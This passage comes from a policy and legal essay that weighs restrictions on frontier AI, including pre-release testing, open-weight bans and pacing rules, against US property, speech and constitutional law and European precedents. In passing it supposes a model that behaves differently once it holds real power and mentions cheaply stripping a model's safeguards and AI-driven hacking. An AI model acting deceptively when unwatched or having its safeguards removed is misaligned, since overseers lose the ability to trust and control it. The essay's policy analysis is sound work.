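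An American company that sells access to closed models has a commercial reason to call open ones dangerous, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, confirmed part of the finding. It called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. That is a weaker claim than saying the model equals Mythos Preview, but it supports the same conclusion about a ban. If the most capable open weights are already Chinese, stopping American companies from publishing weaker ones does almost nothing to limit attackers. If an American company were about to publish something better, the ban would keep it from attackers until a Chinese developer caught up, which in this example would take about five months.

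The chairmen's findings also suggest that American rules can affect Chinese models indirectly. The chairmen say that much of China's apparent progress comes from American models, because developers there used fraudulent accounts to collect the models' outputs and replicate their capabilities. Published American weights would be even easier to learn from. A pacing rule might also slow Chinese developers by giving them less to copy. That would weaken the racing objection, because the rule would raise China's chance of taking the lead by less than critics fear. But nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on copying, and state money would continue to fund the rest. The chairmen report that China is no longer safely six months behind in some areas, particularly cybersecurity.

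Testing before release can also miss unexpected dangers. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, a paper first written for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, points out that nobody has a complete list of dangerous capabilities, and that people often discover what a model can do long after millions have started using it. Tests therefore work better against known dangers, such as help with a pathogen, but they can still reduce the risk a good deal if known dangers make up most of it. A government can require approval for every model sold in its country, including those from foreign companies, but it can't intercept every download.

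Compulsory testing passes the second step fairly easily. A pacing rule passes if safety researchers use the extra time well and rivals do not take the lead. A domestic ban on open weights has the weakest case, unless it covers models clearly ahead of anything people can already download, or China agrees to a similar limit. The chairmen mention reports that China has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. An American ban would achieve much more if China did so.

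### Would something milder do?

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* sets out the main alternative to restriction. They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who may have powerful AI, such as licensing developers or stopping open releases. They think these policies become nearly impossible to enforce as knowledge and hardware spread, and also concentrate AI in a few companies whose failures would then hurt everyone.

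They would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm wherever the technology comes from. One of their examples is phishing. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it will go to customers or to victims, so email filters and web browsers are better places to stop the fraud. Governments can also fund tools that find software flaws before attackers do, collect reports of incidents and protect whistleblowers. These measures leave companies free to release what they like and also work against foreign models.

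The case for relying on resilience depends on having enough time to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. But organisations also adopt defences slowly. The House Intelligence Committee warned about Chinese telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE in 2012, and small carriers kept buying it for years, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model were only five months apart. In late September and early October 2026, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The attackers used a hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, according to public reports that the chairmen cite.

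A simple calculation shows how restriction and resilience affect each other. Suppose defenders start work as soon as a closed model reveals a new danger, and a ban on open weights keeps the same capability from attackers for five months.

| Time defenders need | Months of exposure without the ban | With the ban | Exposure removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 years | 24 | 19 | 21% |
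| 5 years | 60 | 55 | 8% |

A ban on open weights is most useful where defenders are quick, and without investment in resilience it mostly postpones attacks. A government that imposes a ban therefore has more reason to make that investment.

Resilience is also a poor answer to extinction, because nobody would be left to recover. The defences would have to prevent the catastrophe, against an AI that might be better at hacking than the defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such an AI will appear suddenly, and they expect ordinary controls, such as limits on what a system may access, to hold. The dispute over whether a measure is necessary is therefore partly about how fast AI will improve.

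A milder measure rules out a stricter one at the third step only if it protects people equally well. The European Commission applies the same condition and adds that authorities can reduce some delayed harms only at the moment of exposure. Publishing a model's weights is such a moment. If defences will take two years to build and the danger may arrive in one, resilience does not yet protect people equally well. A temporary restriction can then be necessary until the defences are ready, but a permanent one is much harder to justify.

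The other two measures also have milder alternatives. Audits may be enough without compulsory approval, as long as companies act on bad results. A pacing rule is meant to gain time, which monitoring automated research does not do. Voluntary delays have gained little so far. Anthropic's six-week pause, for example, gained an estimated two or three days. A pacing rule is therefore easier to defend at the third step than at the second, because if slowing down would help, it is hard to think of a gentler way to do it.

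### Who bears the cost?

The three measures put their burdens on different people.

| | Testing before release | Ban on powerful open weights | Pacing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies that sell access | Delay and the cost of tests | Almost nothing, and fewer free competitors | Most of the burden, because their next models come later |
| Companies that publish weights | Delay, and possibly a refusal | Loss of their business model at the frontier | A burden only if they spend enough on research |
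| Small companies that build on others' models | Later access | Fewer cheap models that they can adapt | Later access to better models |
| Open-source programmers and researchers | Later access | No way to study or modify the strongest models themselves | Existing models stay available |

The costs and benefits of compulsory testing are easy to weigh. Testing that cost the whole industry and its customers $10 billion a year would be worth the money if it cut the annual risk of extinction by about 1 in 330,000, with each American life valued at $10 million. This calculation excludes the smaller disasters that testing could also prevent.

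A pacing rule imposes a much heavier burden, but it falls mainly on large developers and their investors. They also gain the most from the race, so the rule is fairer than one that burdens bystanders. Users lose too, because they have to wait for better models and any medicines those models would help develop.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor) uses a ban on open weights as its example of a policy that is hard to justify, because the ban mostly burdens people who do nothing dangerous with the weights. A ban could also backfire if start-ups that use open weights because they are cheap switch to Chinese models, which the House chairmen want to prevent. The chairmen's 12 recommendations include building American open-weight models and barring Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws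 rebuke*).

These recommendations would protect American companies from depending on China and from hidden flaws in Chinese models, but they would not stop an attacker from downloading the same models. An American open-weight programme would also have to match what Chinese developers give away, so it could not coexist with a ban that starts below that level.

### Who has to prove what?

When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, the result often depends on who has to provide the evidence. EU law requires companies to show that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For most other products, consumers or the authorities have to show the danger. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary, explains that regulators may shift the burden of proof to a producer case by case but not as a general rule.

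Even for medicines, where a company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before approval, the regulator must justify withdrawing it afterwards. Under the Artegodan judgment, the regulator needs "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubts about the drug, but it can act while scientists still disagree.

Miotti wants AI companies to carry the burden of proof from the start. Models trained with less than a certain amount of computing power would face no new rules. Above that level, a company would have to present evidence that its model keeps the risk of extinction acceptably low. Above a second, higher level, initially 10²⁴ operations, only an international research institution could develop models. That cap is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold and roughly the computing power used to train the original ChatGPT, so today it would stop a large part of the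 industry. When Miotti proposed it, the vast majority of AI development used far less computing power.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to provide this evidence. Miotti concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety" and says companies may have to find new methods. The paper's model is nuclear power, where American regulators aim to keep a reactor from raising its neighbours' risk of dying of cancer by more than 0.1 percent. Engineers can estimate that added risk because they know how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI turning against people.

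Testing alone can't fill the gap. To be 95 percent confident that something fails less than once in a million uses, a company needs about three million independent trials without a failure. That many trials are feasible for a chatbot, but they show little about the risk of extinction if the model behaves differently once it has real power. So above the first level, Miotti's rule would amount to a ban until researchers make progress. That may be a reasonable policy, but it has to pass the proportionality test as a ban, which is harder than passing it as a safety check.

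The critics' position has the same problem in reverse. If a regulator must prove that a model could cause extinction before acting, it will never act. Whichever side has to prove something unprovable will lose, so the standard of proof matters more than who bears the burden. A workable rule would require things that people can show. One of Miotti's examples is evidence that bypassing a model's safeguards would cost more than $100,000. Zhipu's model would clearly fail, since removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. A closed model might pass, and outside testers could check the claim by trying to bypass its safeguards.

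### When the stakes have no limit

The proportionality test assumes that a measure's burden can outweigh its benefit. If the possible loss, L, is infinite, this can't happen, because the expected gain, (p₀ − p₁) × L, is infinite for any measure that reduces the risk at all. A moratorium would pass the test, and so would closing every data centre in the country.

The third step also stops working, because a stricter measure nearly always removes slightly more risk than a milder one. When the stakes are unlimited, even the smallest difference justifies the stricter measure. That leaves only the suitability test, which almost any restriction would pass because it might help a little.

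Infinite stakes also support opposite policies. One person can argue that a moratorium slightly lowers the risk of extinction, and another that racing ahead of a careless rival lowers it. Each policy then has an infinite expected benefit, and if each might also increase the risk, it has an infinite expected harm too. Infinity minus infinity has no definite value, so the calculation can't show which policy is better.

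Few people set L to infinity, but a very large finite L has nearly the same effect. If L counts 100 trillion future lives at $10 million each, a measure costing $300 billion breaks even if it cuts the risk by 1 in 3.3 billion. No study could detect an effect that small, or even tell whether the measure raised or lowered the risk.

Arguments about precaution can have this problem even when they don't mention future generations. Druzin and colleagues derive a duty to regulate from the claims that the risk of extinction is generally agreed to be "non-zero" and that the potential harm is enormous. These claims support every proposed measure equally, so they can't show how far a state should go.

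### Putting a limit back

A government can avoid the problem by using finite values when it decides whether to coerce someone. Even if it counts only Americans alive today, it can still justify a $300 billion measure that cuts the risk by more than 1 in 11,000. The European Commission's rule against aiming for zero risk has a similar effect, because authorities must choose a level of protection and can stop when they reach it. In the earlier example, audits cut the risk from 2 percent to 1.2 percent, and a moratorium would cut it to 1.1 percent. If the government had decided that 1.5 percent was acceptable, it would have no reason to go beyond audits. Few people would accept 1.5 percent, but those who reject it have to name another figure and defend it.

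Officials should also have to show that a measure would work. Before imposing it, they could publish two forecasts that are usually missing, one with the measure and one without it, and explain how the measure would work and what rivals would probably do. The forecasts will often be wrong, but critics can examine them. If the claimed benefit is far smaller than any plausible error in the estimate, it shouldn't count in the measure's favor.

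Defined triggers keep a strict rule from covering harmless models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have federal agencies and national laboratories publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require its own safeguards, much as laboratories that handle deadlier pathogens need stronger containment. A rule on open weights could use a relative trigger and apply only to models clearly more dangerous than those anyone can already download. That would avoid pointless bans, but each reckless release abroad would loosen the rule at home by raising the level of danger a new model must exceed before the rule applies.

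Triggers based on computing power are easier to check but go out of date. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold lets through increasingly dangerous models. Miotti accepts that someone would have to keep revising the threshold.

Expiry dates matter more for extinction risks than for most others. The European Commission would keep a precaution in place while the evidence is inconclusive and the risk seems too high, with reviews that depend more on scientific progress than on set dates. That works for a food additive, which scientists can eventually test. The evidence about extinction may never become conclusive, so a measure with no end date could last indefinitely. But companies may wait out a rule with a fixed end date, which would lapse even if the danger had grown. Requiring a new finding for each renewal, as the FRONTIER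 Act does for its 90-day orders, deals with both problems as long as officials don't renew out of habit.

World trade law also requires a country that restricts food imports on incomplete evidence to look for the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. The European Commission says that tight budgets do not excuse long delays in that work. A similar duty would usefully require a government that ordered an AI pause to pay for the research that could show whether the pause was still needed.

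## What do property, speech and constitutional law allow?

American judges rarely apply the full proportionality test to a business regulation. They ask more narrowly whether the government has taken someone's property, whether it has restricted speech, and whether the official who gave an order had the power to give it. A developer may lose on property and speech and still win because the official lacked that power.

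### Taking a company's property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. A regulation that burdens property heavily enough can count as a taking, known as a regulatory taking, even if the owner keeps possession. An owner who wins a takings claim normally gets money while the rule stays in force, so takings law affects how much the government must pay to stop a business model more than whether it may do so.

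Most claims go through the test from Penn Central v. New York City (1978). The city had refused to let the railway company Penn Central build an office tower of more than 50 storeys on top of Grand Central Terminal, a protected landmark. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

- how much the rule cost the owner
- how far it upset reasonable expectations on which the owner had based an investment
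- what kind of action the government took, since a physical invasion looks more like a taking than a rule that adjusts burdens across the community

Penn Central lost, largely because it could still earn a reasonable return from the station.

Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992) gave owners a simpler rule for extreme cases. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and the state then barred him from building houses on them. The Court held that a regulation which leaves land with no economically beneficial use is a taking, however good the reason for it, unless property or nuisance law already prohibited that use.

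A developer barred from releasing a model would have difficulty relying on Lucas. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in that judgment that owners of property other than land should expect that new regulation might make that property worthless, at least if its only profitable use is sale. In 2015, in a case about raisins, the Court kept this distinction but held that the government must pay when it physically takes goods. The government would therefore probably owe compensation if it confiscated a model's weights. If it only banned their release, a court would probably apply the Penn Central factors.

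Suppose a company spends $5 billion training a model that would be worth $20 billion if the company could sell it freely. Congress then bans the model's release because it could help people make weapons.

**Cost to the owner.** If the company may still sell filtered access, and its $20 billion model is then worth $12 billion, the 40 percent loss is very unlikely to be enough to require compensation. In 1915 the Court upheld a Los Angeles ban that cut the value of a brickyard from about $800,000 to $60,000, and the owner received no compensation. The company would have a stronger claim if it could not use the model even internally. But the judges would also have to decide what to compare the loss with. In Penn Central, the Court considered the whole site and refused to treat the air above it as separate property. If the judges similarly compared the loss with the value of the company's whole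 AI business, and that business was worth $200 billion, even a total loss of the model would be only 10 percent.

The date training began could decide a developer's property claim against a ban on releasing its model. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that Monsanto could have a claim for secret pesticide data it gave the government while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted after Congress changed the law. A developer that starts training now already knows that several bills would restrict what it may release, so it is in a weaker position than one that finished before anyone proposed a ban.

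A general rule against a demonstrated danger is easy to defend. When Kansas banned alcohol in the 1880s, the Supreme Court ruled that the state owed nothing to a brewer whose buildings had lost most of their value. A rule that applied to a single company, or that let the government use the company's AI model, would look much more like a taking. Test results showing that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen would help the government defend a rule more than a forecast of extinction would.

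Even if the company won, it would not automatically get its $5 billion back. Compensation is based on market value, and few buyers would pay much for a model that exposed them to enormous legal claims.

In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, partly because land recovers its value when a ban ends. A frontier model may not recover its value after a temporary halt, because within six months rivals may have overtaken it and nobody will pay a premium for it. A developer could fairly argue that a pause destroys a model's value in a way that only a permanent ban would destroy the value of land. That argument would be weak against a pacing rule like California's SB 27, which lets existing models stay on sale.

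The developer would lose on most of these facts. Its case would be strongest against a sudden, total ban aimed at one company on weak evidence.

### Is a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment protects speech against government restriction, and it matters most for open-weight developers and researchers because they publish their work. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that it probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights. Both are sympathetic to restriction, and Scher's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They still find serious obstacles to one of the two policies they consider.

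The leading dispute over software concerned Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote as a graduate student. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption as a weapon and required a licence to publish it abroad. Bernstein argued that his code was a way of communicating ideas to other researchers, and a federal judge agreed. A panel of appeals judges also agreed in 1999, but only for source code, which people write and read. The panel left open the status of object code, which a machine executes. The court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Mark and Scher point out that the case therefore sets no binding precedent.

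Weights look more like object code, since they are billions of numbers that no one reads for their meaning. An open-weight developer could reply that researchers do study them, and that publication is how the developer contributes to science. But in 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech and still upheld a judge's ban on it, because the ban targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A court could use the same reasoning to uphold a rule against weights that help attackers break into hospitals.

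Pre-release approval is a prior restraint, meaning that the government blocks publication in advance instead of punishing any harm afterward. Courts distrust prior restraints, but Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold an approval requirement for AI models if it has proper procedural safeguards. The usual precedent is Freedman v. Maryland (1965), about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof there.

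Under Freedman, an AI regulator would have to convince a judge for every model it wanted to block, whereas in drug licensing the company has to convince the regulator. The court-order requirement in Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which critics thought too weak, is close to this. However, the Court has since held that permits which ignore the content of speech, such as those for events in a park, do not need all of the Freedman safeguards. Whether an AI rule ignores content is debatable. A test of whether a model can hack a bank is mostly about function, but instructions for making a pathogen are information. A licence that depended on a model's political opinions would certainly not qualify for the exception.

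Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder. The model is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some nuclear research secret even if private scientists produce it. Mark and Scher call such classification a classic prior restraint, which a court will presume unconstitutional unless the publication poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

The government once met this standard with an argument about annihilation. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would limit the freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war that killed everyone, so he stopped it. The government dropped the case that autumn after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether he was right.

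Warren's reasoning looks like premise 1, that the possible loss is vast, but everyone also knew that hydrogen bombs worked, and the Atomic Energy Act specifically covered the information. A paper on a more efficient way to train models would threaten nobody immediately, and another laboratory might publish the same idea within months. The larger and more distant a feared catastrophe is, the less it helps to meet a test that requires immediacy.

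Courts can block even disclosure rules on free speech grounds. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because it made them express opinions on controversial subjects. A rule requiring companies to publish test results is therefore less likely to be struck down than one requiring them to publish an opinion about the risk of extinction.

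### Orders without a statute

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike and he believed a stoppage would endanger American soldiers. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer. No statute gave him this power, and Congress had considered granting a similar power five years earlier and declined.

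The part of the case that lawyers use most is a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | At its strongest | Halting a model under the FRONTIER Act, if it becomes law |
| Said nothing | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | Halting a model when no statute mentions the subject |
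| Prohibited or rejected it | At its weakest | Halting a model after Congress has voted down that power |

In the middle category, Jackson thought the outcome would depend on events, so convincing evidence of an imminent disaster could help a president there. Such evidence could not replace a statute in the other two categories. Jackson also wrote that the framers had suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

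Agencies need authority from Congress too. The Supreme Court named the major questions doctrine in a 2022 climate case. Under this doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Mark and Scher conclude that an approval system for AI would need new legislation. They also doubt that an agency could write rules fast enough, because the normal procedure can take years and AI changes within months.

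### What the White House asks of developers

Officially, a developer doesn't need the president's permission to release a model. The governing text is Executive Order 14409, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It sets up a voluntary procedure:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified process to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
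2. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access.

The order expressly rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence. Trump cited only his authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and named no statute. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that he could not have made the procedure compulsory without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried. The article also points out that the 30 days run until the trusted partners get the model, and that the order sets no date for public release.

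Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a private letter that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic then withdrew both models for all users. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce often sends such letters about chip sales to China, but had never used one so broadly.

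The letter's legal basis was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it relied on a regulation about military intelligence in a few listed countries, though the letter covered citizens of every foreign country. It also relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Under the regulations, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. But Fable's customers see only its answers, not its weights or code, and the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

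Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to release, because foreign laboratories copy its abilities by collecting its answers. The article finds this unpersuasive, because people can also laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations don't treat showing someone object code as an export of this kind. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce ended the order a week later (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*), so a judge is less likely to settle the question. In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

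The White House soon asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, but did not order it to. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July. Later that month a White House official denied that the administration approves private releases, while CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that it had begun to choose who gets the newest models.

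The administration finished its voluntary framework in August and has kept it secret. The group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still did not know in mid-October which models the framework covered. That makes it impossible to list exactly what a developer must now do before release. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the Anthropic order turned a voluntary procedure into a licence that no statute authorises. The Center, a think tank critical of Trump, wants Congress to let the executive restrict models temporarily, with public disclosure and access to the courts.

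### The SI Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord on what they call super intelligence. The companies promised internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that none of these promises is legally binding.

Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a few days later, and its work includes carrying out the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until about 12 February to work out how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers and began building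 a system for laboratories to report hacks and other incidents. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reporting. According to a White House account of the first meeting, nobody discussed new laws or rules.

*Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) reports that the SI Force met six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, on 3 December to set safety deadlines under the accord. The demand that developers hire outside auditors by 31 December is part of this effort. The White House has not cited a statute that would let the task force punish a company for missing a deadline, so as far as outsiders can tell, a company that missed one would break a promise but not the law.

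It would still be taking a risk, because the government also buys AI, grants export licences and opens investigations. Officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, now also report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

If a court treated the White House's requests as orders, they would fall into Jackson's middle category at best, unless the export statute covers them. But a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge. It might still have a claim under Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963). In that case, a Rhode Island commission sent booksellers lists of objectionable books and asked for their cooperation. The commission couldn't ban books, but it told booksellers that it passed names to prosecutors, and the Supreme Court treated its advice as censorship. A developer would have to show a comparable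 threat, and also that releasing a model is speech. It would probably rather cooperate than sue a government that may regulate it for years. This is a practical argument for a statute such as the MONITOR Act, even for the companies, because it would give them published criteria and a decision they could appeal.

### Europe and the German nuclear exit

Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises the freedom to conduct a business "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". That wording makes it one of the Charter's weaker rights. The broadcaster Sky had paid for exclusive rights to football matches in Austria, but EU law required it to let other channels show short clips in their news. Sky could charge them only the extra cost of providing access, which was zero. In 2013, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the rule and said public authorities may limit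 business freedom in many ways in the public interest.

Vague approval rules are more vulnerable to legal challenge. Greek law let officials refuse mass redundancies after considering factors such as the state of the labour market. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that these criteria were too imprecise for employers to predict a refusal or for judges to review one. An AI regulator that could reject any model it considered "unacceptably dangerous", without defining the term, would face the same objection.

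Germany's exit from nuclear power is the nearest precedent for ending a whole line of business because of a possible catastrophe. In 2000 the government and the utilities agreed to phase out nuclear power gradually by capping how much more electricity each plant could produce, and a 2002 law put the agreement into effect. In late 2010 a new government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. Three months after the extension became law, the reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted down, and parliament reversed course, closing eight plants at once and the rest by fixed dates up to the end of 2022.

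The Federal Constitutional Court upheld Germany's nuclear exit in December 2016, holding that parliament could respond to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new danger in German reactors. EU judges had been stricter in the Artegodan case, where regulators withdrew medicines without new data. The cases differ because an elected legislature may change its mind about how much risk a country accepts, whereas a regulator applies criteria set by others. If judges followed this approach for AI, a parliament could use contested forecasts to justify banning a type of model more easily than an agency could.

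The court also decided that the exit was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired anything. It still ordered compensation for electricity that the 2002 law had allotted to some companies but that they could no longer produce, and for money that companies had spent on their plants because they relied on the 2010 extension. It did not order compensation for the loss of the extra years that the extension had granted.

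Compensating the utilities took much longer. Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but the court found it inadequate in 2020. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.43 billion: €1.425 billion to Vattenfall, €880 million to RWE, €80 million to EnBW and €42.5 million to E.ON. As part of the deal, Swedish state-owned Vattenfall dropped a separate claim for about €4.7 billion under an international energy treaty.

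The government fared worse in court over the first shutdowns, which officials ordered within days of the Fukushima accident. RWE challenged the order against its Biblis plant, and in 2013 the courts found it unlawful because the state of Hesse had not given the company a proper hearing.

### Investment treaties

Investment treaties let a foreign company bring a claim against a government before private arbitrators instead of the country's own courts. An American developer could not use one against the United States, but might use one against a country where it had built data centres.

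Philip Morris has twice taken governments to arbitration over cigarette packaging rules. One claim, for about $22 million, was against Uruguay, which had made health warnings cover 80 percent of each packet and allowed only one version of each brand, so the company had to withdraw several kinds of Marlboro. In 2016 the arbitrators ruled for Uruguay and ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs. They held that states may protect public health in good faith without compensating businesses that lose money as a result, and that Uruguay could rely on international research without doing its own.

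In the other case, Australia required plain cigarette packets without logos. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary after the government announced the plan, so that it could bring a claim under Hong Kong's investment treaty with Australia. The arbitrators dismissed the claim in 2015 as an abuse of the treaty. Tobacco companies had already lost in Australia's High Court, which held that the government had restricted their trademarks without acquiring any property.

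An AI developer could argue that the harm is disputed, which Philip Morris could not credibly do because nobody seriously disputes that smoking kills. Arbitrators might look more closely at a ban that rested only on forecasts of extinction. A specific promise would help the developer even more. If a government had attracted a $10 billion data centre by guaranteeing not to limit research there for ten years, and then imposed a pacing rule, the company would have a much stronger claim.

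### Who should pay?

Judges in these cases rarely ruled that safety had to give way to profit. Governments lost when a president acted without a statute, when officials skipped a hearing, or when a legislature broke a promise that companies had relied on when spending money. A carefully drafted statute therefore helps supporters of AI restrictions more in court than a higher estimate of the risk of extinction.

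Whether the law requires compensation is a narrower question than whether fairness does. In 1960 the US Supreme Court said that the takings rule stops the government from making a few people carry burdens that the public as a whole should bear. If halting one developer's model makes everyone safer, it may seem fair for taxpayers to share the cost. But nobody pays a factory to stop poisoning a river, and people who think the developer never had the right to endanger others will see no reason to pay it either.

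A duty to pay also makes governments consider whether a restriction is worth the money. After South Carolina lost its case against David Lucas over a ban on building on his two lots, it bought the lots and sold them for building. That may show that the ban was never worth what it cost, or that a state will give up a sensible rule when its own budget is at stake.

An owner who expects full compensation also has no reason to avoid an investment that the government will probably stop. The economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro analysed this problem for land in 1984. In the earlier example, a company spends $5 billion to train a model worth $20 billion. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the government will block the model.

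- Without compensation, the company expects 0.2 × $20 billion = $4 billion, which is less than the cost, so it does not train the model.
- If the government refunds the training cost, the company expects $4 billion + 0.8 × $5 billion = $8 billion, so it goes ahead.
- If the government pays the full market value, the company expects $20 billion whatever happens.

Either form of payment leads the company to build a model that the public will probably have to pay to keep unreleased. The German judgment suggests a way to avoid this. It protected money that companies had spent between autumn 2010, when parliament approved longer reactor lives, and mid-March 2011, when the government suspended them. A legislature could likewise compensate developers for training runs begun before it announced a restriction, but not for those begun afterwards.

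## What precedent would it set?

Compensation can make up for one developer's loss, but other people may worry more about what the government will do next. Those who call AI restrictions a dangerous precedent make at least three predictions, any of which could be right without the others. Emergency powers may outlast the emergency, the reasoning used against AI companies may spread to any technology for which someone can imagine a terrible outcome, or officials may use safety powers to pursue other goals.

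### What each prediction has to show

The economist Robert Higgs popularized the first prediction in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that the US government grows during wars and depressions and shrinks afterwards, but never to the size it would have been without the crisis. The top rate of income tax, for example, rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918, and by 1925 it had fallen only to 25 percent. Higgs compared this to a ratchet, which turns only one way. He thought the main cause was that people who have lived with wartime controls come to see them as normal.

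To prove a ratchet, a critic has to show that a power adopted to meet a danger lasted after the danger faded, and that it would not have grown anyway. If the danger remains, most people will want to keep the power. Growth that would have happened anyway is hard to rule out. Sweden, for example, stayed out of both world wars and still ended up with some of the highest taxes in the world.

The prediction that restrictions will spread can be about logic or about politics. Logically, the full argument doesn't apply to every technology with an imaginable worst case, because the other five premises would also have to hold for each new restriction. An argument that used only premise 1, the size of the possible loss, would apply to all of them.

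Politicians may extend a restriction to cases that its original justification doesn't cover. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh described several ways one law can lead to another. Some laws make the next step cheaper or easier. Once a city has cameras on its streets, it costs little to add software that recognises faces, and a register of data centres built for audits would make a moratorium easier to enforce. Other laws change people's attitudes, because many people assume that whatever the government already does must be reasonable. A later restriction would be good evidence that the first had spread if its supporters relied on the first to argue for it, or could not have enforced it otherwise.

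Officials sometimes use a power for purposes other than the one it was created for. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a 1917 law on trading with wartime enemies, although the country was at peace. Congress approved within days, and many economists think the closure helped to end the banking panic. This single case doesn't show how often officials stretch their powers or that the result is always bad.

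### Four earlier restrictions

| Restriction | What it stopped | How long it lasted | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Private ownership of reactors and their fuel; publication of nuclear secrets | Reactors 8 years, fuel 18 years; the secrecy continues | Licences for private reactors from 1954 |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | 7 months | Safety guidelines, which officials later relaxed |
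| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | New federal money for making certain viruses more dangerous | 3 years | Case-by-case review, then a broader pause in 2025 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | In force since 1989 | Stricter limits and more chemicals |

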